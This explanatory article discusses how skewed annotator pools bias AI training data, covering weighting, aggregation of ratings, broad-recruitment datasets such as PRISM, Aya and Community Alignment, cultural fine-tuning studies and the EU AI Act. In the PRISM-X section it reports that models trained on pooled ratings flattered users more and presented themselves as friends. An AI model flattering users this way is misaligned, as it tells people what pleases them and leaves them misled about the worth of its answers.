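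In the invented example from the first section, 60% of Western people and 40% of others found a comment offensive. Weighting would move the pool's expected figure from 56% to the correct 42.4%, but the figure would depend mostly on 20 people. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 100² ÷ (80 × 0.15² + 20 × 4.4²) ≈ 26.

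The weighted pool of 100 therefore gives estimates about as precise as those from 26 people drawn at random from the population. A quota of 12 Western and 88 non-Western annotators would need no weights, so its effective size would be the full 100.

A builder who has already hired the first 100 annotators can keep them. Hiring 60 more non-Western annotators and recalculating the weights would raise the effective sample size to about 101. Reaching the same precision by hiring more people in the original 80/20 mix would take about 290 extra annotators.

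Weighting a small pool can increase the error if the groups hardly differ. With the 20-point difference in the example, weighting lowers the typical error (systematic error and chance combined) from about 14 points to 10. If the groups differed by only five points, it would raise the error from about 6 points to 10. Weighting helps only when the groups differ by more than about 12 points for a pool of 100, or about four points for a pool of 1,000.

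Weighting also cannot correct the result if the 20 people are unrepresentative. If all 20 came from the country in the first section where 55% of people find the comment offensive, the weighted figure would be 0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 55% = 55.6%, hardly better than the unweighted 59%. Weighting gives those 20 people's answers more influence, but it cannot supply the answers of people missing from the sample. A quota of 88 people from that one country would have the same problem.

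In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used for weighting are related to how people annotate. Weighting by country, for example, will not correct for an excess of graduates. Builders also need reliable population figures for each trait and truthful answers from annotators.

The same researchers tested a simple form of weighting, which copies the answers of under-represented annotators until the groups are in the right proportions. They used real labels on 3,000 tweets to simulate a population split equally between lenient and strict annotators. The balanced dataset had six annotators of each type per tweet. The skewed dataset had six lenient annotators and three strict ones, and a corrected version of it included each strict answer twice. They then trained a small language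 model on each dataset.

For offensive language, the model trained on the corrected data estimated the share of people who would object to a tweet about as well as the model trained on balanced data. The model trained on the skewed data gave worse estimates, especially when the two types differed widely. But all the models predicted yes-or-no labels about equally well, because those labels change only when the estimated share crosses a threshold. Copying answers brought no clear improvement for hate speech, which was rarer, except on tweets that the original annotators had disagreed about.

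This was an easy test for weighting. Copying the strict answers only reduced the effective number of annotators per tweet from nine to eight, while the 80/20 pool would need 29 copies of every non-Western answer. The simulated annotators also differed only by type, so the three strict ones were always representative of other strict annotators.

### Keeping every annotator's label

A majority label discards information that later users may need. If the makers of the invented dataset publish only the label "offensive", nobody can work out the figure for the whole population or for Western users alone. Publishing individual labels with annotators' backgrounds makes both calculations possible, but it also makes the file larger and increases the risk that someone will identify an annotator. Developers must still decide how to combine the labels, because a filter has to either remove a post or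 leave it up.

Publishing separate results for each group avoids having to choose a population and shows where groups disagree. But a result for a small group is imprecise. If 40% of 20 annotators call a comment offensive, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. A panel with five people from each of 20 countries would provide very little information about any one country, so the number of annotators should appear beside every result.

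Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether combining ratings affects a trained model. Through Prolific, they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who used five-point scales to rate 1,761 model answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used them to train seven models.

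| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. The amount of data probably explains part of the result, since keeping every rating gave 5,475 labels, about three times as many as keeping one label per answer. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the method that kept only unanimous answers had about 260 to learn from.

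However, averaging also gives one label per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every individual rating. An average retains some of the minority's opinion, which a majority vote removes. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against majority votes, but it gives little reason to prefer individual ratings to averages when training a model. It also measured only how toxic the models were, so it does not show whether raters in the minority would have preferred the results.

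### Whose ratings train the model

Ali and colleagues also trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. These differences are smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

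A higher score for emotional awareness is not necessarily an improvement for everyone, because Black raters judged the answers by a different standard and found them more emotionally aware than White raters did. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But if its ratings are closer to those of White raters, as most models' ratings were in an earlier annotation experiment, training on White people's ratings would raise the score almost automatically.

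The trial shows that a group's ratings can measurably affect a model. It did not compare models trained on American and German ratings, so it does not show what effect nationality has.

Raters also influence which finished model a developer chooses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated this choice in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using ratings of 21 models. They drew groups of participants, picked the model each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. Small groups chose poorly more often than large ones, and models chosen by a single demographic group tended to suit people outside that group less well.

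In the American sample, a panel of 100 White people appeared to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but its choices were worse for non-White people. The average for the whole population would not have shown that loss. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four shown, so no panel could have chosen a model that suited nearly everybody.

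### Datasets built for breadth

Some dataset makers have tried to correct the skew by recruiting more widely from the start. The *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) contains instructions and answers from a large multilingual community. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) at Meta introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

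| | Aya Dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 2,997 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 110 | 75 | 5 |
| Content | 204,000 prompts with answers | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons |
| Language | 65 languages | 99% English | 66% in other languages |
| Recruitment | Community project | Prolific | Data-labelling platform |

Kirk and colleagues set quotas for the 1,500 places in PRISM. They allocated 600 to the United Kingdom and the United States because Prolific's census-matched samples for those countries required at least 300 people each. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas meant to give each region a similar number of people. They acknowledge that the sample is still skewed towards White, Western and educated people, and that everyone in it speaks English.

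Recruiting this widely did not require a large budget for participants. The 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so paying them all cost about £16,000 before the platform's fees. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

A dataset with more countries usually has fewer people from each. Outside the United States and the United Kingdom, PRISM averages about 12 people per country of birth, and a percentage based on 12 people has a margin of error of nearly 30 points. Community Alignment averages about 720 people per country, which would reduce the margin to about four points, but it recruited annotators only in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, leaving out Africa, the Middle East and East Asia. PRISM is therefore better for finding out whether a model fails some group unexpectedly, and Community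 Alignment is better for measuring opinion in a few countries.

Aya asked fluent speakers to write new material and revise existing examples in their own languages. Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers working on African languages, also relies on speakers to build datasets. Contributors to such projects can choose subjects that an outsider would not think to request. This may help explain why the Culture Funnel audit found far more cultural content in Aya than in the standard instruction set.

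The main drawback is how much of people's time it takes. According to *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a model trained partly on this data, the collection took a year. It yielded about 68 examples per contributor and 3,100 per language, far fewer than the millions of items in standard instruction sets. The model's training languages did not include Wolof, a West African language, so the developers left out roughly 4,500 examples. Contributors may therefore do the work and still not get a model that works in their language. Kirk and colleagues similarly note that the people who supply feedback data seldom share in the profits.

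There is less evidence about how these datasets affect models. The Aya model was trained on several sources at once, so its scores do not show how much the community's writing contributed. *PRISM-X* tested the effect of PRISM more directly. Researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the pooled ratings, and 530 of the original participants compared it with the ordinary version without knowing which was which. A third version also learned from each participant's own earlier ratings, and a fourth received a written description of the participant.

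| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Training on the pooled ratings clearly made the model more popular, but much of the gain came from longer answers. Participants' odds of choosing an answer rose 57% with each extra 100 characters, and adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled version's advantage. The two versions trained on ratings also flattered users more and presented themselves more as a friend.

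None of this shows that PRISM's diversity caused the gain, because the study had no comparison model trained on the same number of ratings from a narrower pool of people. The main results also average over all participants, so they do not show whether the gain was larger in countries that models usually serve badly.

### The answers raters can choose from

A diverse panel of raters can do little to reduce the skew if all the answers it sees reflect the same values. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that appeals to their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, raters who wanted a religious one cannot express that preference in their ratings.

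To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in Community Alignment's five countries. Participants chose between answers written to express different values along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of the human preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

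Developers usually generate the options by sampling several answers independently. On average, a set of four answers sampled this way contained a traditional answer 15% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

They also tested whether models could learn from the more varied options. They took PRISM's prompts and had a GPT-4o judge choose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition. After training on independently sampled options, a model expressed the chosen value better than the original model about half the time, no better than chance, even when the options came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied options from one model, the rate rose to about 70% to 90%.

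The experiment is good evidence that the range of options limits what a model can learn. But it did not use Community Alignment's human ratings, so it does not show that the dataset improves models for Indians or Brazilians. In addition, the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. A model asked for a "traditional" answer may also write an outsider's idea of one, in which case people with traditional values would still have no answer they liked.

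### Training on cultural material

Developers can also add cultural material to the training data. The most common training remedy in the papers Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed was fine-tuning, a further round of training on example questions and answers.

Sahu and colleagues tried two versions of this, using the tags from their Culture Funnel audit. They translated 50,000 English prompts from a standard instruction set into 66 languages, giving 3.1 million items. In one experiment, they further trained a finished multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on only the 15% of items tagged as cultural. In the other, they trained an unfinished version of the model on all the items, with and without markers, which are short labels giving an item's subject, task, language, place and type of culture.

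| Test | Finished model | Change after cultural items only | Model trained on all items | Change with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural knowledge | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| Social bias (higher is better) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |

Training on cultural items alone barely improved the norms score and made the model noticeably worse at mathematics. The choice of items probably limited the benefit, because the 475,000 cultural items, spread across 67 languages, come from only about 7,000 different English prompts. Translating a question about Thanksgiving into Hindi adds no information about India.

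Cultural knowledge scores also differed very widely between countries, which the average does not show. When the questions were in local languages, the finished model correctly answered 64.4% of those about the United States but only 12.1% of those about Ethiopia. After the cultural training, the figures were 66.9% and 11.5%. These small changes could be due to chance, but the training did not close the gap.

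The markers look more promising, although the 8.0-point gain was the largest of four comparisons on the norms test. When the model answered immediately, the markers raised its score by 8.0 points on questions in several languages and by 2.8 points on questions in English. When the researchers told the model to reason step by step first, the markers lowered its score by 3.9 points in the multilingual version and 3.7 in English. Writing the labels may lead the model to take into account the country and the kind of question before it answers, which step-by-step reasoning would do anyway. That could explain why the gain disappeared, but it doesn't explain why the markers lowered the score.

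The gain cannot be attributed to the cultural labels alone either, because the markers also described subject, task and language. A fairer test would compare a model trained with only those other labels to one that also had labels for culture and place. Sahu and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Even with markers, the model scored below the finished Tiny Aya Global on every test except social norms.

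Material written about one country has produced more consistent gains. In *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a training set from South Korea's social studies curriculum. They started with 357 learning goals and kept the 158 specific to Korea. Language models turned each goal into questions, a Korean researcher checked and corrected them, and four other models wrote answers at three levels of difficulty. With translations into English, Chinese and Japanese, the set contains 34,128 question-answer pairs.

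They then trained Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model, on this and other material. CLIcK, BLEnD and CulturalBench test knowledge of Korean culture, and KorNAT tests agreement with Korean social values and common knowledge.

| Training material | CLIcK | BLEnD | CulturalBench | KorNAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 84.2 | 58.5 | 67.9 |
| CultureBank | 61.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| General questions translated into Korean | 61.5 | 85.3 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
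| Curriculum text | 63.3 | 86.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| Generated questions, without the curriculum | 63.6 | 87.0 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Generated questions, with the curriculum | 66.2 | 89.1 | 63.4 | 74.4 |

The full method did best on every test, but the version without the curriculum achieved 57% to 88% of the improvement, depending on the test. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising detailed answers about Korea, using facts the models had already learned. This would fit the earlier finding that models sometimes fail to use cultural facts they have learned.

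CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions from TikTok and Reddit, did no better overall than general questions translated into Korean, and it lowered the KorNAT score. Yoo and colleagues suggest that its posts mostly describe how outsiders see a culture. If so, the result supports the earlier argument for recording a text's origin separately from its subject.

A national curriculum has its own bias toward the version of a culture that a government has approved. Yoo and colleagues warn that a model could inherit disputed accounts of history, and that the method suits South Korea better than countries with several distinct cultures. All four tests were about Korea, so they did not measure whether the model became worse at answering questions about other places.

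Fine-tuning a model on one country's culture does not reliably make its answers more like those of the people there. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models before and after cultural fine-tuning, scoring how well their answers matched those of different demographic groups. Fine-tuning towards Germany improved 42.5% of 1,440 scores and worsened 49.7%. For Mexico, the figures were 40.8% and 48.5%. Within the target country, each kind of training improved only 18 of 48 scores. Learning facts about a country and matching its people's opinions seem to be separate problems, so a dataset that helps with one may not help with the other.

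### Legal requirements

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Developers must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. The article sets no quotas for annotators or countries, and a hiring tool meant only for Portugal would not need to represent Nigeria. The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education.
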